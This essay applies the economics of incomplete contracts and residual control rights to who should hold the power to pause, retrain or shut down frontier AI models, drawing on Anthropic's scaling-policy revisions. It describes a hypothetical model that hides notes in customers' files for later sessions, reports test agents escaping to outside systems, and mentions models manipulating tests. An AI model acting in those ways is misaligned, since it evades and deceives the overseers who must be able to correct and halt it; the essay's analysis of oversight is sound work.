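# Who Should Hold the Power to Pause, Retrain or Shut Down Frontier AI Models

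## Ownership as the right to decide what a contract leaves open

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one costs so much that only a few developers hold such models, but many others depend on them, including firms that build them into products and employees who use them for work. Stopping a model therefore does harm, though leaving a dangerous one running may do more. People disagree about who should have the power to choose. Economists who study ownership, most of whom were not thinking about computers, developed a precise way to frame this question.

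Suppose a developer sells access to a model that banks, hospitals and software firms use every day. Its engineers find that, on long tasks, the model hides notes in customers' files, and that later sessions of the model read these notes and act on them. Nobody has been harmed. No customer contract or statute covers this behavior, and the company's safety policy sets thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, not for this. Someone still has to decide whether to keep the model running tomorrow.

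That person could pause the model by taking it out of use for a time, retrain it until the behaviour stops, or shut it down for good. Each of these is a halt decision. They differ in cost and in how easy they are to reverse, so the best holder of the power to pause may not be the best holder of the power to shut down.

The power to halt a model is useful only while the model's weights stay private. The weights are the very large file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers that it owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can stop all use by refusing requests, and it can swap in a retrained version without asking customers to do anything. If the developer publishes the weights, people who download them can keep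 running the model on their own machines, and the developer can no longer stop or change those copies.

### Specific rights and residual rights

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties are to do in every situation that may arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) describes real contracts as "poorly worded, ambiguous", with important things missing. He recalls that in 1983 he and Sanford Grossman arrived at the question of who has the right to decide about the things a contract leaves out.

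In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish two kinds of right. A specific right is a power that a contract, statute or policy spells out for a named situation. A residual control right is the power to decide anything those documents leave open. They define owning an asset as holding the residual control right over it. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a set number of copies, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press has the right to decide.

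Grossman and Hart agree that a contract clause could assign any single right. For example, a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door could contract for the right to choose which part of the mine to dig. But a mine has many features, each of which may matter in a different contingency, and listing them all costs far more than handing over general control with a few exceptions.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea of ownership to the power to exclude other people from using an asset. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who works on it. Hosted access to a model fits this definition closely, because the company that keeps the weights decides whose requests the model answers. A pause amounts to excluding everybody at once.

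### How control changes what people invest

In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties always reach the efficient decision in the end, whoever holds the right. If the printer and the publisher can both see that a second run would be profitable, they will agree on a price and print it, whoever owns the press. Ownership changes how they divide the proceeds, and how they expect to divide them changes what each is willing to spend beforehand.

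The model has two dates. At date 0 the parties sign a contract that does little more than allocate ownership. Each then makes an investment that pays off mainly within this relationship. The contract cannot specify these investments, because they are too complicated to describe or because no court could check them. By date 1 the circumstances are clear, and the parties bargain over decisions that nobody could have described in advance but that are now easy to describe. If the bargaining fails, each owner does as it likes with its own assets, so a party that owns more can hold out for more.

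In Hart's lecture, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters ten years into the power plant's coal contract. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant sits beside this mine and would pay heavily to bring coal from another. This is hold-up, which means using control over something another party depends on to extract better terms after that party has invested. The plant's builders can foresee this, so they may build at an equal distance from several mines and bear higher transport costs for as long as the plant runs, a loss that occurs even if no dispute follows.

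Suppose a developer can spend 30 on adapting a model to a new use, and the result is worth 50. The work is worth doing because it creates 20 more than it costs. But suppose another party controls the weights and can refuse to let the adapted model run. By the time the two negotiate, the developer has spent its 30 and cannot get it back, so they bargain over the full 50. An even split gives the developer 25, which is 5 less than it spent. A developer that foresees this does not start. If the developer controls the weights, it needs nobody's consent, keeps the 50 and does the work.

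A payment in advance would not get the project done, because the developer would keep the money whether or not it did the work. A payment conditional on the work would, but the theory concerns work that no court can verify. With an even split, the developer drops every project whose cost lies between half its value and its full value.

Grossman and Hart's bargaining rule gives the general form. Each party receives what it would have had without an agreement, plus half the gain from agreeing. Let $S$ be the total value when the parties agree, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be what each would get if they did not. Party 1 then receives

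$$D_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - D_1 - D_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(D_1 - D_2).$$

In the example, $S$ is 50 whoever is in control. If the other party controls the weights, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0 and the developer gets 25. If the developer controls them, $D_1$ is 50 and the developer gets all 50. Ownership matters only through the $D$ terms. The parties always agree in this model, but half of each party's incentive to invest comes from what would happen if they didn't.

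Hart and Moore's example has the same structure but adds a third person. A chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both skipper and customer, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. Each additional person whose consent the chef needs reduces the return on the skill. Hart and Moore also derive a result against giving two parties a veto over the same asset, which bears on proposals to share the power to halt a model.

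Suppose the other party in the developer's case also has a project to invest in, say a testing method that costs 30, is worth 40 and works only with access to the weights. If the developer controls the weights, the other party expects only 20 from its project and drops it, so the total gain is the 20 from the developer's project. If the other party controls them, the developer drops its project and the total gain is 10. The developer should therefore have the weights. If the testing method were worth 55, the total gain under the other party's control would be 25, and the other party should have them instead. Giving control to one party takes it away from another, and Grossman and Hart conclude that it should go where the investment matters most. When both investments matter, they favour leaving each party in charge of its own assets, so that both invest moderately.

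Control can also lead to too much investment. In Grossman and Hart's version, an owner may invest more than is efficient because the owner captures so much in the later bargaining. Hart and Moore rule this out by assumption and concede in their conclusion that, without the assumption, hold-up can be a good thing. Someone who believes that developers already invest too much in making models more capable might therefore want the power to halt models to be held by someone else, partly because this would discourage such investment. But the same change might also discourage spending on safety, which would concern anyone who thinks developers already spend too little on it.

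Grossman and Hart (1986) also argue that a single party who controls everything cannot make a binding promise to interfere only when interference does some good, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody can specify in advance in enough detail for a court to enforce. A halt power wide enough to cover the hidden notes could also be used in a dispute over prices, and no contract can fully separate the two uses.

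### Where a halt decision breaks the assumptions

These results rest on strong assumptions. The parties have the same information at date 1, bargaining costs nothing and always ends in agreement, both sides have enough money for a side payment, and no one outside the bargain gains or loses. The results also assume that the contract cannot cover the investments, the later decisions or the benefits. Grossman and Hart show that if it could cover either the investments or the decisions, the outcome would be efficient under any ownership.

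The basic theory assumes the parties can bargain efficiently, which is implausible for decisions to halt an AI model. The developer knows much more about the model than a regulator or a director does, negotiation may take longer than the danger allows, and most of the people a dangerous model would harm have no part in the negotiation. If bargaining did work, the parties would agree to stop any model whose danger outweighed its value, whoever held the right to halt it, and ownership would affect only who paid whom. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that when information is unequal or bargaining is costly, residual rights affect the total value as well as its division, and halt decisions meet those conditions. The basic theory shows how taking control away from a developer may reduce investment. Whether a given holder would stop the right models is a separate question that depends on what the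 holder knows and stands to lose.

The assumption about people is just as fragile. Grossman and Hart suppose that choosing how to use an asset takes no special skill and that an owner can always find a subordinate to carry out the choice. But as Hart points out in his lecture, buying the coal mine is worth little if nobody else can run it, because the manager can hold up the new owner from inside. Shutting down a hosted model takes few people, but retraining one takes people who know how it was made, and a holder of that power without such people would depend on the developer's staff.

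Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, extended a model of this kind to include harm to outsiders, and asked who should decide whether a software agent may act inside a user's account on an online platform. If the platform decides, it can hold up users and the agent's maker once they have invested. If the user decides, the agent's maker spends too little on safety, because some of the damage falls on other people. They also observe that the same technical restriction can protect a platform's security and shut out its rivals. A power to halt a model can likewise be used for both purposes. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate anything about real disputes.

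A deeper objection is that incomplete contracts do not matter at all. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties can plan for unforeseen events without describing them, if they agree in advance how to divide whatever their relationship turns out to be worth and adopt a procedure that gives each side an incentive to report that worth truthfully. If such a procedure works, ownership loses its special role. According to a VoxEU column on Hart's work, this argument turned his later research away from residual rights and towards the idea that a contract shapes what each side regards as fair treatment. Other theorists replied that the procedure breaks down when the parties are slightly unsure of each other's beliefs, a reply the column treats as a quibble. The objection is serious for coal mines but weaker for a dangerous model, because the procedure collects valuations from the contracting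 parties, and the largest losses would fall on people who signed nothing.

Data on who owns what fit the theory fairly well. Grossman and Hart studied American insurance, where either the company or the selling agent may own the client list. They predicted that agents would own the list where renewal depends heavily on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which clients renew often, and about 12 percent in life insurance, where policies run for much longer. According to the VoxEU column, George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that ownership of long-haul trucks moved from drivers to firms once on-board computers let firms see how drivers treated the trucks. The theory predicts this shift when a contract can cover conduct that it couldn't cover before. This evidence supports the claim that control goes to the party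 whose investments are hard to monitor. It doesn't concern safety, and the claim is too narrow to settle who should be able to stop an AI model.

### Profits, regulation and management

People often run the residual control right together with other powers and claims that surround a company.

Ownership usually combines control of assets with a claim on profits, but the two can be separated. In Hart and Moore's account, a firm that wants a share of another firm's verifiable profit can contract for it, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants control of the assets. Investors can hold non-voting shares, and a body can have votes without any claim on the earnings. Whoever holds the power to halt a model therefore need not gain from its sales or lose when they stop.

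Regulators' powers are usually specific rights. A statute might let an agency order a model off the market once the agency finds that it gives substantial help in making biological weapons. Grossman and Hart describe an owner as having every right over an asset that the owner has not given away and that the government or someone else has not taken by force, so such a rule removes the developer's control in one situation and leaves it in the rest. In the case of the hidden notes, the agency would have no power to act and the developer would decide. The difference between specific and residual rights is a matter of degree, though, because a statute that lets an agency order whatever measures it considers necessary comes close to transferring the residual right itself.

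Day-to-day management is also different from holding the residual right. Grossman and Hart write that shareholders as a group control a corporation and delegate that control to the board of directors. The board appoints executives, who hire the engineer who takes a server offline. The engineer has real power, but it is delegated and can be revoked. The holder of the residual right is the person or body that can overrule everyone else on a matter the rules do not cover. Hart and Moore admit that their model cannot explain how control is delegated inside a firm. This gap matters because employees will probably handle the first hours of any real halt decision.

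### Who could hold the right over a halt decision

The developer's board holds the power to pause, retrain or shut down a model by default, because the company owns the weights and its directors decide what no rule has settled. They have the best access to the facts and can act quickly, but they also answer for a business that loses revenue whenever the model stops.

A government could hold the right in two ways. It could regulate the company, leaving it in private hands but taking the power to order a halt, even in unforeseen cases. Or it could acquire the developer or its weights and decide directly. Government ownership also raises the question of who should own assets that produce public goods, which economists have written about separately.

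An independent trust is the least familiar candidate. Its members have no financial stake in the company and choose some or all of its directors. The trust does not run the models and may never issue an order about one, but its choice of directors influences the board that does.

Each of these holders can go wrong in several ways. A missed halt is a failure to stop a model that should have been stopped. A false halt stops a model that was safe enough to run. In a pretextual halt, the holder stops a model, or threatens to, for a reason other than the danger it cites, such as to get a better price or a political favour. Using a halt power for hold-up is a pretextual halt. A developer that expects this has the same reason to cut back as the developer who expected 25 for work that cost 30.

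## Why decisions to pause, retrain or shut down a model cannot all be written in advance

If a contract or statute listed every situation in which a model must stop, the developer would have little to fear from a halt ordered on a pretext. Whoever held the power to stop the model would have no discretion to misuse, and the developer would know before investing when it might lose the use of its model. How close anyone can come to writing such a rule depends partly on what they want to stop.

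### What each decision stops

A pause is temporary, and the developer keeps the weights and expects to resume. An order to pause has to specify what to stop, because a developer can suspend a training run, outside customers' access, its own staff's use of the model, or a single capability without stopping the others.

Retraining changes the weights so that the model behaves differently. The old version can stay in service until the new one is ready, so a holder who wants the model off in the meantime has to order a pause as well. Retraining can also fail, or remove useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

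A shutdown ends all use of a model with no plan to resume. The developer may keep the weights or delete them, an important difference that the word "shutdown" does not convey.

| | Pause | Retraining | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | A training run, outside access, staff use or one capability, for a time | The present behaviour, once a changed version replaces the old one | All use, indefinitely |
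| Way back | Resume with the saved weights | Restore the old weights, if the developer kept them | Restore stored weights; after deletion, pay to train again |
| Who bears the cost | The developer, if training stops; customers too, if access stops | The developer, and customers whose products relied on the old behaviour | The developer and every customer |

Pausing, retraining or shutting down a model does not affect stolen or published copies of its weights, and it does not undo what the model has already done. The hidden notes, for example, stay in customers' files until somebody finds and deletes them. Retraining is also a weak defence against a thief. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, judged that someone holding the weights could almost certainly strip out safety training for less than 1 percent of the cost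 of training the model. A halt may not even reach every authorised copy, because other companies distribute Anthropic's models. Anthropic undertook to write safety terms into its contracts with them.

### Staff-only models, older versions and filters

A developer can pause outside access to a model by withdrawing it from the public while its own engineers go on using it. This deals with customers who might misuse the model, but not with theft or with a model that sabotages the company's own work. Anthropic judged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, that sabotage is for now most likely to become possible inside AI companies, which use their models to help build and test the next ones. Someone with the power to stop only public sales could not address this danger.

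Replacing a model with an older version looks to customers like a change of product. For the newer model, it is a pause if the developer means to bring it back and a shutdown if it doesn't. It isn't retraining, because the weights don't change. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, if the company could not make a model safe enough quickly, it would replace it with one below the danger threshold and restore the stronger model once the safeguards were ready. This works only if the older version lacks the fault. If engineers have just discovered the hidden notes, an earlier version may have been writing them too.

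A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. Adding one isn't retraining, because it leaves the weights unchanged. It amounts to pausing one capability for everyone whose requests pass through the filter, but it has no effect on anyone with direct access to the weights. Filters have the advantage of being quick and annoying customers less than a withdrawal does. Anthropic committed in 2025 to choose, among measures that were safe enough, the one that changed customers' experience least. If a law let an agency order a model paused, retrained or shut down, the developer could reply that its new filter was already a pause. Someone would then have to decide whether it was, without an answer in the statute.

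### A rule written in 2023

Anthropic's voluntary policy is a useful test of how far a written rule can go, because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and explained many of the changes. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release whenever its models became capable enough to need safeguards it did not yet have.

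Anthropic would test its models every three months and after each fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning the computation needed to reach the same performance without better methods. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave warning before the dangerous level, with a sixfold margin. If a test gave warning and the safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, staff would lock the weights and senior managers would meet to consider deleting them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had indicated, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

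A rule that requires a halt when a model reaches a set threshold is a serious attempt to specify a duty in advance. The argument that no such rule can be complete rests on three premises: nobody can list every danger beforehand, nobody can measure well whether a model has reached a threshold, and no court could verify that it had. If the dangers cannot be listed, some halt decisions will stay unwritten however good the tests and courts are. Poor tests and unverifiable thresholds would be a problem even for the dangers a rule does name.

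### Dangers missing from the list

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined only the level its models had reached and the next one up. Anthropic left the later levels undefined because it expected that early definitions would not last, but it promised to define each one before training models that might need it. It dropped that promise in March 2025. The May 2025 version of the policy named cyberattack as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold because the company did not yet know where to put one.

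In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left the test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No written threshold had covered such an event. Anthropic's thresholds at the time concerned chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by widely trusted models, and the automation of research. According to Tahiti Infos, in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, so far without serious consequences.

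People can foresee some dangers in general terms, but probably nobody can describe them exactly enough to attach the right response. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a model that escapes during internal use, but there was still no rule that fitted the actual case, which involved models far short of the self-sustaining systems that the policy was concerned with.

Drafters can try to cover unforeseen cases with a general clause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control of a model depends partly on whether developers will "hold it back when something looks wrong". A rule in those words would cover the hidden notes, the July incident and probably whatever comes next. But someone would have to judge what looks wrong, and that person would in effect hold the residual control right.

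Another approach is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a model is stopped unless its developer shows that it is safe. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. But the developer then had to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no important danger. It therefore still has to defend a list of dangers, and somebody has to judge whether that defence is good enough.

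### Measuring a threshold

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology is its main example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

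Automated research is even harder to define. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic has defined the next threshold up in several ways within a few months. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, because readers could take the wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress stayed level. Anthropic conceded in version 3.4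 of the policy (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Drafters can still write a rule when measurement is poor if they set the trigger low and accept some false alarms. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it turned on stricter safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. This was tolerable because the safeguards were mostly filters and better security, which the company could add at reasonable cost. If the same doubtful evidence triggered the withdrawal of a model that hospitals used, false alarms would be far more disruptive, and the people affected would press for a higher trigger. A rule becomes harder to keep as the tests get worse and the halt gets more severe, so written rules are most practical for mild measures and least practical for shutdowns.

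### What a court could establish

In Maskin's *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, as in Grossman and Hart's model, the parties know what each has invested but a court cannot check it. With a frontier model, even the developer may not know whether a threshold has been crossed.

No court enforces Anthropic's policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and on how to interpret ambiguous passages. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were right.

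Still, a court could verify some things. Courts often hear expert witnesses on difficult technical matters, and some parts of the 2023 rule were easy to check. When Anthropic reviewed the rule's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to show the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence. A judge could have established all of this from the company's records.

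A contract could therefore tie a halt to facts of this sort, such as a missed test, a score, an amount of computation or a written finding by a named evaluator. But a score can stop reflecting the danger it is meant to measure. Developers have reason to train towards it, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate the tests. An evaluator's finding avoids some of these problems, but the evaluator then decides when the model stops. Anthropic would prefer, in the long term, that third parties judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, which would move the discretion out of the company without removing it. Speed is also a limit. Damages that a court awards years after a missed halt may deter carelessness, but a model that is doing harm has to stop within hours.

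### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. For future models, it has replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely.

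Two promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, it will hold back until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. Where a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals pose the danger anyway, the board and an independent trust must now approve it. Elsewhere the company has substituted public goals, which it grades itself. Missing one would be embarrassing but would not stop a model. One goal was to build an internal method that beat outside bounty hunters at finding ways past its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier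 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records it as met in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One, the ambiguity of the thresholds, concerns what a rule can express. The others concern the consequences of keeping the rule. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company acting alone: the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible". None of these other reasons made the rule "pause if the safeguards are not ready" any harder to write. The episode is good evidence that thresholds are blurred, and better evidence that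 a company will drop a clear rule when the disadvantages of following it alone look too great.

Anthropic and its critics agree that judgement has replaced a rule, but disagree about how firm the rule was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause and the revision as the most significant so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the new version as giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he credits the company with saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that the company could always revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound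 itself. A commenter on that piece recalled employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

The texts support the employee on the narrow point. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and by May 2025 a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But in the 2023 version Anthropic also warned against a race to the bottom and said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, which readers could fairly take as a promise.

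In April 2026, after the revision, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and the July version of its policy commits it to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the policy doesn't list. It used that freedom in November, when it suspended the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Its managers decided on the training delay without any threshold having triggered it. According to Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Amodei called the delay a proactive step that no particular safety risk had prompted.

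### Contracts over payoffs

The argument so far assumes that a rule has to describe events, which Maskin and Tirole (1999) dispute in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that the parties need only be able to put probabilities on how much each will gain or lose. A developer and its customers need to foresee that some fault may make the model not worth running, agree how to share the loss, and describe the fault when it appears, but they need not imagine hidden notes in advance. Maskin and Tirole add that the theorists they criticise already assume people have this foresight. The developer who refused to spend 30 because it expected only 25 back was making such a forecast.

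Maskin and Tirole's theorem requires that when two events have the same payoffs, learning which one occurred reveals nothing about any earlier conduct that a court could not check. This condition is a problem for safety. Suppose two faults would each cost customers 10 million dollars, but one mostly appears when the developer has skimped on testing, while the other can strike even the most careful developer. A contract written purely in payoffs would treat the faults alike and lose a way of rewarding care, so in this case it is better to describe the event. The theorem also assumes that the parties know the same things when they sign, which is seldom true of a developer and its customers.

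The better-known dispute concerns renegotiation. To get honest reports of what a deal is worth, the parties agree beforehand on a penalty that hurts both of them if their reports conflict. Suppose a year's use of a model is worth 100 to a developer and its customer together, an honest report would leave the developer with 40, and the penalty is shutting the model down for the year. If both expect the penalty to stand, the developer reports honestly, because 40 is better than nothing. But once the reports conflict, both sides would rather cancel the penalty and split the 100. The developer therefore lies, because it expects to get 50 instead of 40.

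Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) replies that Maskin and Tirole's result fails when the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole had accepted the need for that commitment in general, but claimed that the result survives renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. The penalty could then be a gamble over money. Both parties would rather avoid the gamble beforehand, but once the draw settles who pays, they have nothing left to renegotiate. This argument may be right about two firms sharing a profit, but it requires a great deal of a company and a regulator deciding whether to switch off a model. Even if Maskin and Tirole are right, authority would still have a purpose, since Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) argues that a theory of complete contracts might explain ownership and authority too.

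Halt rules have a familiar problem, which is that nobody may be willing to enforce the penalty. If a rule threatens to take a widely used model offline for a year, both the company and the enforcer will want to cancel the penalty when the time comes. A policy that a company adopts for itself is weaker still, because the company can change it without persuading another party. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the company's own policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Customers and members of the public who had relied on the 2023 pledge had no vote on whether to keep it.

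## When a power to stop a model is believable

A company's directors, a regulator or a group of trustees can have an undisputed right to stop a model and still not use it, because they don't hear about the danger in time or because they prefer to keep the model running. The power to stop a model is believable if other people expect the holder to use it in an emergency because doing so will be in the holder's interest. Developers, customers and the public form that expectation long before an emergency happens, and it changes how they behave.

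### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its example, shareholders have limited control over the directors they elect. Top executives may dominate those directors, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

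In Aghion and Tirole's model, the gap comes from who has information. A superior and a subordinate choose one project from several, or none. At first neither knows what any project would yield, but each can spend effort finding out. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, even if the subordinate wanted another. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be far worse and their interests overlap enough to make his choice worth accepting. He then has real authority, although she still has the right to decide.

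Suppose directors can always overrule managers, but find out the facts for themselves only 20 percent of the time, while managers do so 90 percent of the time. The directors then make their own choice in 20 percent of cases. In another 72 percent, which is 90 percent of the remaining 80, they approve what the managers propose. In the last 8 percent, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

The superior checks less when she supervises many subordinates and when the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept the annual report as it stands. In the hidden-notes case, engineers might tell the directors on a Friday that the notes are harmless and that a filter will be ready on Monday. A director who can't check either claim over the weekend will probably agree.

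The subordinate also influences how much the superior can find out. If he tells her what he knows, it is easier for her to investigate, and once she is well informed she may overrule him. If their interests differ enough, he does better by keeping quiet. Similarly, an engineer who expects a report of odd behaviour to close his project for months has a reason to play the behaviour down. So moving the right to halt a model from its developer to an outsider can reduce how much people tell the outsider.

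In this model, closer supervision also discourages the subordinate from searching for good projects. He gains from searching only when the superior hasn't found a good project herself, so if her chance of being informed rises from 20 to 60 percent, his reward for searching halves. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for known offences such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. Safety work includes both. Checking that a developer ran a required test is monitoring, but looking for dangers that nobody has listed is closer to the search in their model. It would be a poor outcome if a holder's investigators merely replaced the developer's own.

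A superior who knows less than her subordinate can sometimes still have power over him. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that she approves his proposal blindly only because, in their basic set-up, even his favourite project is no worse for her than doing nothing. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, and he can give her proof that she can check, she can refuse everything until he has ruled that project out. Likewise, a holder who knows little about models could refuse to allow any model's release until its developer has shown that it lacks a particular fault.

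A power to stop a model is most believable before release, when a refusal leaves things as they are. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can start a project without permission and a superior who can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She stops it only if letting it continue would be worse for her. Whoever holds the power to stop a model may likewise tolerate one that hospitals already use, even if they would have refused it at review.

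In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). An outsider could hardly have learned that from published documents. But METR's access depended on Anthropic's invitation, and Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators can inform whoever holds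 the power to stop a model, but they cannot stop one themselves unless someone gives them that right.

### Promises that stop suiting the person who made them

Even a fully informed holder may fail to act. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why with the example of a flood plain. A government does not want houses built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

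Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice at each date is the best one available, given what people have already done and that later choices will be made the same way. The best plan is often inconsistent, because part of its value comes from how people respond to it in advance, and once they have responded, that reason to stick to it is gone. Patents are an example. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it does the most good, but if a government always allowed this, people would soon invent less.

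The Nobel Prize committee (2004) identified this time consistency problem as the paper's key insight when it honoured the two economists. The problem doesn't depend on bad motives. Kydland and Prescott write that the case against discretion isn't that policymakers are "stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households whose goals don't conflict.

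A promise to pause a model can fail in the same way. The employee who defended Anthropic's revised policy had helped develop such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes one aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company has said that it cannot safely train a model of a certain ability without certain safeguards, its staff have a strong reason to get those safeguards ready. Much of the promise's benefit therefore comes before the company reaches that threshold. If the company gets there without the safeguards, pausing can no longer speed up the earlier preparation. A pause would still reduce the danger, but the company may not think that enough to justify what it would lose.

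Anthropic's change of policy only partly fits this account. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models needed the hardest safeguards, the world would see the dangers clearly and governments would coordinate, and it says that some of its hopes have failed. A promise may reasonably change when the facts do, whereas Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when nothing unexpected happens. Yet Anthropic released itself from the promise before it faced the situation it most feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead. It wrote in a later edition of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

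Mowshowitz asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people's reactions to commitments it later dropped. Someone who took a job there or saw less need for regulation because of the 2023 pledge cannot go back and choose again. Williams and Freund think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. That is sound advice for a company that has already decided not to follow its commitments, but it doesn't give outsiders a promise they can rely on.

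Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. They also recommend institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies, and suggest, as one possibility, that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. A similar delay on Anthropic's revision of February 2026 would have kept the old pledge in force until February 2028. But nobody can write rules for every dangerous model, and a dangerous model is often the kind of emergency for which Kydland and Prescott allow exceptions. In those cases, the remaining approach is to give the power to someone who will want to stop a model when that is right, such as an independent body whose members lose nothing when sales stop.

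### What a holder weighs

A simple condition shows what "want to" depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that the model, if left running, causes a particular harm, and let $L$ be the size of that harm in money. Let $d$ be the share of the harm that halting avoids if rivals continue, $s$ the share of the loss that the holder counts, and $C$ the holder's own cost of halting. The holder halts when

$$p \times d \times s \times L > C.$$

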